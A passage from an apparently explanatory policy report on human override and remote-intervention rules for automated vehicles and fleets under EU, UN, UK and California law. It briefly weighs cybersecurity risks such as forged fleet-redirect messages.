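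The guidance is voluntary, so the agencies can revise it without waiting for a legislature, and an unsuitable definition does not force anyone to disconnect a recloser. It also means the agencies cannot make a utility spend money on drills. A regulator could require a tested fallback and leave the technical details to guidance.

### Rules for vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars and trains mainly to existing vehicle and railway law, so neither of its new dates gives car drivers a right to override AI. The August 2028 date applies to a different group of products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account under Articles 102 to 109, which amend the separate laws on vehicles, trains and aircraft. Article 14 may therefore influence future car rules, though it does not apply to cars directly. AI that manages traffic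 signals could fall under Annex III, with the December 2027 date, if it counts as a safety component.

European vehicle law requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU applies, has more detailed rules for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. A driver can take over by steering or braking, but a light knock on the steering wheel must not be enough to override the system. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

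Ten seconds is much longer than drivers usually need to take over, although in one study they took nearly 20 seconds on average. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down and stops automatically, so safety does not depend entirely on the driver. However, the rule gives little protection against an attack that hides an obstacle, because the car may never alert the driver to take over. The automatic stop may also leave the car in a traffic lane, which is not always safe.

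A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 155, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, including attacks through the servers that communicate with their cars. The United States does not apply these UN regulations, and Senator Markey's investigation found no federal limit on delays in remote assistance.

Laws on driverless vehicles must specify what a person outside the vehicle may do. A 2022 EU regulation lets a remote operator intervene but not drive, so the automated system stays in charge. This limits what an attacker could do with the operator's link, but the operator also cannot steer the car out of danger when the automated system cannot handle a situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The government plans to bring the full regulatory scheme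 into effect in 2027.

Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has allowed emergency officials to tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a way for them to speak to a remote operator from beside the car. These duties address problems such as a dispatcher's long wait on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout.

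But a message that can redirect a whole fleet is also attractive to an attacker. A false one could keep taxis away from people trying to leave a dangerous area, or send hundreds of cars onto the same few streets. Two minutes leaves little time to check by telephone whether the message is genuine. The company and the emergency services would need to agree beforehand how to authenticate messages and how to cancel one sent by mistake.
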